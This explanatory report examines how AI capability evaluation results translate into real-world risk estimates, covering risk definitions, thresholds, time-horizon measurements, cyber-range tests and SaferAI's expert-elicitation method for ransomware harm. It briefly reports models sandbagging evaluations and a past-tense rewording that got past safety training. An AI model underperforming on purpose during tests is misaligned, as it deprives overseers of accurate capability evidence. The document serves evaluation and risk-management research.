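# Translating AI capability evaluations into real-world risk estimates

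## Why is a capability score not a risk estimate?

A **capability evaluation** tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Testers give the system a fixed set of tasks under stated conditions and report a **success rate**, the share of tasks or attempts that it completes. The tasks may be hard multiple-choice questions, programming problems or office work in a simulated company. A **benchmark** is a standardised evaluation that researchers use to compare systems. Developers and governments also test for skills that could do damage, such as helping with a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that drew on more than 100 experts, notes that highly consequential decisions about releasing models rest partly on evaluation results.

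A **risk estimate**, unlike a capability score, measures how likely and how large a harm would be once people are using the system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure capability, and it objects that capability scores are "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". A success rate is not expressed in units of harm, and it leaves out who would use the model, against whom, and how the damage would occur.

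### Hazard, harm and risk

A simple example in Touzet and colleagues' paper is an event tree, a diagram that starts from a single event and branches wherever things could go either way. This one starts with a company releasing, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can produce highly convincing phishing, which is messages that trick people into giving up passwords and other sensitive data. The first branch is whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, the next is whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, the last is whether the attack compromises critical national infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

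The **hazard** is the source of the risk, here a model with this skill in public hands. The **harm** is the bad outcome that occurs, such as the power failure. A **scenario** is the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm. Touzet and colleagues use Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of **risk**, which consists of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards, defines risk more briefly as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

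A competing standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) prioritises the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI because it concerns harm to people rather than an organisation's activities in general.

To calculate **expected harm**, an analyst multiplies the probability of each scenario by its severity and adds up the results, often in dollars per year. The sum is convenient, but it hides the difference between frequent small losses and a rare catastrophe, and the phishing tree can end in either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes that regulators who set limits on deaths more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value. A common form is a graph of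 how often an accident kills a given number of people or more.

Phishing is much older than language models, so some of the harm would occur without them. The **baseline risk** is the estimated risk if attackers had no useful AI, and **uplift** is the change that AI makes to it. Researchers measure uplift directly by giving one group of people a model and another group only ordinary means, such as an internet search, and comparing how well the two groups do. Bengio and colleagues define a related measure, marginal risk, as the risk a release adds to what existing models or other technologies already pose. The choice of comparison can change the estimate, since a phishing model may add a lot of risk compared with having no AI but almost none if attackers already have a similar model. The baseline is also hard to establish because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, data on the situation without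 AI are often missing.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Testing a model for danger can mean measuring at least three separate things. The first is capability, such as whether the model can write a message that would fool a careful employee. The second is propensity, or what the model tends to do when it isn't pushed toward a particular behavior, such as whether it deceives people without being instructed to. The third is how well the safeguards hold, such as whether a model that refuses a plain request for a phishing message also refuses when the user disguises the request.

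A result on a model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards is poor evidence about the other two. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The training made the models' tendencies much worse with little change in their capabilities. Safeguards can also fail in ways that capability scores don't show. For example, other researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

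A success rate describes how a model performs under particular test conditions, and the model may perform differently under others. Ziosi and colleagues stress that what an advanced system can do depends on the context, the wording of the prompt, the tools it is connected to and the other systems it works with.

A higher capability score can mean more risk or less, depending on the scenario. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides hazards into those of competence, where a system succeeds at something people do not want, and those of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. A higher score on a programming test may therefore indicate more risk of cyberattacks but less risk of faulty software.

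### A decomposition in three terms

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt a method that engineers developed in the Apollo space programme and later took up in nuclear power, probabilistic risk assessment. Its central move is to break a complicated scenario into steps and estimate each step separately. They illustrate it with a formula, which Touzet and colleagues quote in their review of the field:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

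P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". In the phishing case, the first term is the probability that the model can produce convincing phishing. The second is the probability that somebody uses this ability against real victims, given that the model has it. The last is the probability that the attack gets through and does damage, given that somebody tries.

A capability benchmark provides evidence about the first term only. An analyst has to estimate the other two from conditions outside the laboratory. Koessler and colleagues list these as further determinants of risk: the number of malicious actors, their capacity and willingness to use the model, and society's preparedness.

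Because the terms multiply, a first term close to zero makes the product small whatever the other terms are. A convincing low score can therefore come near to settling a question of risk. Wisakanto and colleagues accept an "argument from inability", in which an assessor lowers the likelihood of a scenario on evidence that the system lacks a skill the scenario needs. A high score leaves the question open, because when the first term is close to one, the product depends almost entirely on misuse and defences. This difference matters more as models improve, since assessors can dismiss fewer scenarios for lack of capability.

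The formula is simplified, as Wisakanto and colleagues say. It deals with misuse, so it does not fit a case such as a medical chatbot that accidentally harms a patient. It also leaves out how often the opportunity for each step arises over the period in question. The steps may also depend on one another in ways that a simple product does not capture. Touzet and colleagues illustrate this with an AI model that detects phishing. Real attackers learn from their attempts to get past the detector, so their first 100 failures shape the 101st attempt. Treating each attempt as a separate draw with the same odds therefore understates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

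The formula gives the probability of harm but not its severity. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors judge severity separately, on a six-level scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. Assessors also place likelihood in one of nine bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the top to less than one in a trillion at the bottom, and a table converts each pair of judgements into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because there is no record from which to calculate an exact probability for unprecedented harms. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. This guards against complacency, but the resulting figures lean towards caution rather than being best guesses. Other researchers have built fuller models that divide the path to harm into smaller steps and estimate the harm in monetary terms.

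### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly base their precautions on what their models are capable of. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out the precautions a developer will take if its models reach certain levels of capability. OpenAI uses two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as the kind that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the kind that could open unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before OpenAI deploys a High model, and during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

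In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the framework's upper level. The company had already begun to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar rule. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with a matching set of safeguards, called ASL-3. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Much of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, covers the preparation, publication and outside review of "Risk Reports".

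A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer considers further safety measures necessary. A **risk threshold** is the level above which risk is considered too high. Koessler and colleagues sketch one for cybercrime, under which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use specific numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

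Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people care about harm to society and capability is only a proxy for it. Risk thresholds also put different dangers on the same scale, such as expected deaths or dollars. A company that instead sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for persuasion may unknowingly tolerate far more danger from one than from the other. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

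The main objection to setting limits on estimated risk is that risk is hard to measure. Estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, and testers can evaluate a model's abilities much more easily than its risk. A company that must stay under a fixed numerical limit also has a reason to produce low estimates, so it may be tempted to skew the estimate instead of changing the limit. Setting a risk limit also requires a politically awkward decision about how much harm to accept in return for which benefits, though a capability threshold involves the same decision without stating it.

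Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates should inform those decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. This compromise seems right, but it still requires risk modelling, because somebody has to work out which level of capability corresponds to which level of risk. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting their thresholds had mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. OpenAI now undertakes to evaluate the likelihood of severe harm in deployment with its safeguards taken into account, which is a judgement about risk even if a capability result triggers the safeguards.

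### The evaluation gap

All of this assumes that the test measured the capability correctly. Bengio and colleagues use the term **evaluation gap** for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world, and give three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have performed below their real ability during an evaluation, a behaviour known as sandbagging. This weakens the argument from inability in particular, since a model with a low score may have been able to do better.

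Even sound benchmark results also do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Besides the experiment with warm-sounding models, Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Only deployment shows how different people use a system and what happens when they do.

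Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose system may fail, because they cannot list every use people will find for it. This is perhaps the most troublesome of the three problems for a risk estimate, because an analyst can widen the range around an uncertain number, but the estimate will leave out any scenario that nobody thought of.

### What a translation has to supply

Even a perfect benchmark would supply only part of a risk estimate. To get from a success rate to a risk, an analyst also needs to know how many people or automated processes will attempt the task, how often, and whether they learn from failure. Access matters too, because a model that anyone can download reaches different people from one that a company offers only to vetted customers.

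Risk also depends on permissions, meaning the tools and data a deployed system may use and the actions it may take. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could together enable an attack that no two of them would. Human review may stop a bad output or action before it takes effect, so the analyst needs to know how often reviewers catch one. The last quantity is the size of the consequences, which assessors can estimate from records of comparable events, simulations, the number of users or, failing these, structured expert judgement.

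## How far do test results carry over to real conditions?

Any error in a success rate carries over into a risk estimate based on it. **External validity** is how far a test result holds outside the test, and it matters equally for tests of hacking, office work and biology. Some features of a test raise the score above what a model would achieve in practice, and others lower it below that level. The score can shift in either direction when automatic graders make mistakes or when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

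### Tidy tasks and clear goals

Much of the debate concerns the **time horizon**, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it has an even chance of success. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

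From the start, METR was unsure how models' rapid progress on tests corresponded to real-world impact. Its 2025 article pointed out that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote assistance for an executive.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that most benchmark tasks have a definite goal and an answer that a program can check, while ordinary work often has neither. Models are also easier to train on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

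METR tried to widen its tests in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

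The results cover only two kinds of task, and METR judged the evaluations itself. They are still a reason not to apply a coding score to a scenario that depends on decisions nobody can quickly check.

### Missing defenders and familiar questions

Many security tests include no active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on individual hacking skills. The newer model averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evading detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%. Irregular concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Tests without defenders may therefore leave out evasion, the skill that improved least.

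A model's training data may also include a test's questions or answers, in which case a high score partly measures memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. A commentary by noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, compared this with the model's 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

The drop may have occurred because the model had learned about the older vulnerabilities in training, but the new ones may also be harder. Either way, the lower score is more relevant to attacks that use newly discovered vulnerabilities, while the higher one may be a fair guide to attacks on organisations that haven't fixed old ones.

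### Compute budgets

Language models process text in **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. An AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, uses tokens whenever it reasons or issues a command, and testers usually cap the number to limit the cost. When the cap cuts off an attempt, the testers record a failure even if the agent would have succeeded with more tokens.

For its 2026 study *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised the token budget in steps and recorded how performance changed. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking problems required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some required as many as 50 million. On public software engineering benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

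AISI found that success in its cyber tests rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. The samples were large enough to show this pattern but too small to determine exact success rates. In a study of two simulated networks, AISI measured gains of up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it saw no levelling off. The person running the model needs no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

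A fixed token cap mainly affects long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Time horizons therefore also depend on the token budget. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon on the hacking problems from about 2 hours to 14. When AISI described the suite in an earlier post, its longest problem was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably depends partly on extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the longest task.

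The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. Using the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that horizons on these problems doubled every 4.7 months. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

Extra compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks that more tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying out an attack, and this makes a low token cap especially misleading in tests of hacking. A related paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), adds that a flat result can mean either that more compute doesn't help or that the rules of the test gave the model no way to use it. The paper recommends reporting capability as a function of compute instead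 of as one number. A risk estimate should then use the capability at the level of compute a real attacker could afford, which rises as tokens become cheaper.

### Weak tools and saturated tests

Testers also have to choose a **scaffold**, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its attempts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that attackers may use a different scaffold from the benchmark's, and may build a better one.

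A test is **saturated** when models solve nearly all of it. A saturated test can show that a model is at least as good as the hardest tasks require, but not how much better. This undermines the argument from inability described earlier, which depends on tasks that the model fails.

In early 2026, METR had too few very long tasks to measure the latest models precisely. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the very long tasks it did have, METR had guessed how long humans would take instead of measuring it. Its revised suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), still contained few tasks that were too hard for the latest models. AISI had a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which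 solved almost all of its longest hacking tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

Longer tests are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people complete each task would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including task design.

### How stable are the time horizons?

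METR's time horizons assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, so a tenfold increase in length always adds the same amount of difficulty. An outside analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems, while outside that range METR's assumption was close to correct. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

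The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

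The trend is thus more dependable than the level. It could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. But a risk estimate usually needs the level, because the risk depends on what attackers can do with a particular model now.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest **cyber range** so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers use for practice attacks, and this one has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

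The models worked cheaply and without human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

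Zorz lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. The testers had turned off some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had only the updates available before September 2026. The models also had the narrow goal of recovering the credentials of one administrator account.

The test network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. These omissions could bias the result in either direction, because cloud security tools can stop an attacker but careless users and old equipment can let one in. Other test conditions probably held the models back. AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each improve performance.

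Since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, easy conditions alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded. The result is strong evidence that these models, without safeguards, can get through a well-secured network on their own when nobody responds to the attack. The 100% success rate does not estimate how often they would succeed against a company with a security team. It also does not measure uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

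### The dispute over workplace tasks

The largest published gap between benchmark and workplace performance comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by the writer Ramez Naam, which compares benchmark time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, exceed the internal horizons by factors of 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than these forecasts implied.

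Naam attributes this to researchers favouring tasks they can score automatically, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. If the ratios are right, putting a benchmark horizon straight into a risk model will greatly overstate how much work an AI system can reliably do without help.

For the benchmark side of the comparison, however, Naam uses METR time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, so his ratios include any error in the conversion. He acknowledges the objections that this index may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published the same detail.

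The best reply is another of the objections Naam lists, which is that some real tasks are impossible. People at work sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information supplied, whereas test designers try to avoid such tasks. This difference strongly affects an 80% horizon, because if more than a fifth of requests are impossible at every length, even a perfect system will never reach 80% success.

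Fithian's result is another reason to be cautious about the size of the gap. Naam's figures imply that both internal horizons are well under half an hour, within the range where Fithian found that task length has little effect on difficulty. If the same is true of office work, a small difference in ability could produce a large ratio between the two horizons.

The direction of Naam's finding is still credible because it fits METR's results on judgement, and errors in the human times are far too small to explain a 33-fold gap. But the ratios are not a reliable correction factor, especially for misuse. An office worker needs a system that usually gets the assigned task right, while an attacker can often choose a suitable task, try repeatedly and see immediately whether an attempt worked. For some attacks, a benchmark with checkable goals may therefore be closer to real conditions than office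 work is.

### Whether attackers would use the ability

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco Systems, object that cyber evaluations leave out whether attackers would adopt the ability being tested. In their framework, how often attackers will misuse a model also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them target more victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The severity of the harm depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people can carry out attacks with it.

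Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Language models write convincing messages, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group saw attacks fall sharply in March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Attackers were probably not limited by their ability to write messages, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures. They also cite a 2012 argument by Cormac Herley that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark of how fluently a model writes scam emails may therefore measure the wrong skill.

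Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study covers AI assistants that answer an attacker's technical questions. They wrote 100 neutrally worded requests and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90–99% of the requests and answered 33–55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as only moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques without greatly reducing costs or enabling complete novices to carry out entire attacks.

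A critic could object that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, and that broad testing gives early warning of what may become dangerous. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. These positions are compatible, since a capability test can show researchers where to look before there is evidence that attackers have adopted an ability.

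The argument holds up better today than the case study does. The assistants of 2024 answered questions for people who were already skilled, whereas the models in the Zero Energy test carried out a whole attack for a few hundred dollars or less. That changes the framework's entries for cost and expertise. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that the risk would rise considerably if tools that automate parts of an attack became openly available.

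## How is a benchmark score turned into an estimate of expected harm?

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published one of the first complete procedures for converting a benchmark score into an estimate of harm in dollars per year. The procedure starts from a test result, such as the hardest hacking puzzle that an AI model can solve. Experts then estimate what an attacker could achieve with a model that good, and their answers go into a calculation covering the whole attack. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the experts can judge what solving a puzzle implies about a real crime.

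### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the idea on a single step of an attack. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), describes a hypothetical criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company and now needs working malware (software that does damage or steals data). Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The pilot used **expert elicitation**, a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists, to assess how much AI would raise that chance.

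The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, which roughly measures its difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle a language model could solve, then estimated the chance that the group would succeed with that model's help. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

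Respondents put the chance of success at 30–35% for the models of the time and at 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven of the 20 people invited gave estimates for every puzzle, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

The second range is wide mainly because the participants worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. Members of one group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of the other thought that puzzles are isolated problems, that real malware development is messier, and that few people know how to use a model effectively for it. On the second-hardest puzzle, the first group's final estimates were between 55% and 60%, while both of the second group's were 33%. Discussion may have widened the gap, since one member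 of the first group raised their estimate from 40% to 55%.

Participants all saw the same benchmark result, so measuring it more precisely would not have settled their disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies. The question was also too vague. Participants wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once.

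### From scenarios to risk factors

The full method has six steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes them in general terms, and a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies them to cyberattacks.

SaferAI first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. It classifies attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. There are 560 possible combinations, too many to study in detail, so SaferAI kept nine that were realistic, mostly had historical precedents, and seemed likely to change if attackers used AI. The nine include invoice fraud by amateurs, ransomware against small and large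 companies, sabotage of electricity networks, and espionage by a leading state.

The next step is to split each scenario into **risk factors**, the separate quantities that an analyst has to estimate. There are four main ones:

Expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

An actor can be a whole gang, and damage is measured in US dollars. Treating actors and attempts separately makes it possible to distinguish AI that draws new criminals into a type of attack from AI that lets existing ones work faster.

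The probability of success needs further division. SaferAI uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining entry or spreading through a network. A tactic becomes a step in the risk model only if failing at it would end the attack. An attacker must therefore complete every step, and the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n−1)

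Each term is the chance that an attacker completes a step, given that they completed the one before. Experts need to consider only the previous step because an attacker who has completed it must also have completed all the earlier ones. If an attacker can try two independent ways of completing a step, A and B, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

Murray and colleagues note that narrow questions are easier to answer and to match to a benchmark, but that dividing an attack into explicit steps will leave out some routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for.

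### Estimating the baseline

The third step is to estimate the baseline value of every factor. The figures come from police and government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. Filling the gaps takes a good deal of guesswork. To count the gangs in the small-business ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues assume that the three largest ransomware services have 150 affiliated groups each and five others have 50 each, for a total of 700. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of roughly ten people and that 40% of those attack companies of the right size, leaving 80. Their final baseline counts only gangs that fit the whole scenario, with a most likely value of 10 and a range from 1 to 40.

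Published figures on payments are no more reliable. The sources cited for LockBit, a ransomware service, imply an average payment of about $53,000 per attack between 2020 and 2023, about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025. For companies of the size in question, the same document cites an average payout of $330,000 against an average demand of $109,000. This makes sense only if the averages cover different companies or someone swapped the numbers.

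A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, but only one reviewer was tested, and a reviewer given finished numbers may still accept smaller mistakes.

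### Risk indicators and the question to experts

In the fourth step, the researchers choose a **risk indicator** for each factor, a measurable result on which the factor's value will depend. Incident reports or uplift studies could also be indicators, but SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on a new model. It looked for benchmarks that were not yet saturated, that other researchers respected, and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. It rejected most of the two dozen candidates, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to grade the answers.

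Two benchmarks remained, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is used to estimate factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools. BountyBench, which consists of real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards, is used to estimate factors that involve breaking into systems in ordinary use. Neither tests persuasion or negotiation, although fraud and extortion depend on both.

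BountyBench has no equivalent of the first solve time, so a language model ranked its tasks by difficulty in four ways. The researchers merged the four lists by giving each task points for its position in each, and an expert checked part of the result.

The fifth step is to elicit the experts' estimates. As in the pilot, experts imagine an AI model whose limit is a certain task, but the wording is now more exact. The model solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at harder ones. Experts give a best guess for the factor, its lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then answer again, without having to agree.

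Asking the experts the same question at about five levels of difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the value of the factor. The method's main attraction is that when a new AI model comes out, an analyst can use its score to read the factor's value off the curve without assembling the experts again.

### Combining the estimates

In the sixth step, SaferAI puts everything into a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of quantities connected by arrows. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities whose arrows lead into it. Arrows run from the benchmark results to the risk factors, and from the risk factors to the total harm. When an analyst enters a benchmark level, the risk factors connected to that benchmark take the distributions that the experts gave for that level.

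The experts supply only a few numbers per factor, so the researchers fit a probability distribution to them. For probabilities, they use the beta distribution, which only covers values from 0 to 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a variant of the beta called the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

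**Monte Carlo simulation**, or repeated random sampling, then produces the total. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times and collects the results. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so answers that rest on the same outlook, such as a general belief that AI helps criminals a lot, stay together.

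The output is a range of possible values for expected annual harm. Its width shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

### Ransomware against small businesses

SaferAI used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang steals a company's data, locks the originals and demands payment.

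This risk model has ten factors: the number of gangs, the number of attempts, the chance of completing each of the attack's six steps, and two kinds of damage, the ransom and the cost of recovery. The baseline chance of completing a step ranges from about 30% (getting the victim to pay) to 80% (locking the data). All six steps must succeed, so the attack's overall chance of success is lower than the chance of completing any single step.

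The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to give 50 estimates, including ranges and reasons, and then review them in a second round. Between the rounds, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led an online discussion. The experts' arguments show that a hacking score is of little help in estimating some of the factors.

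| Factor | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
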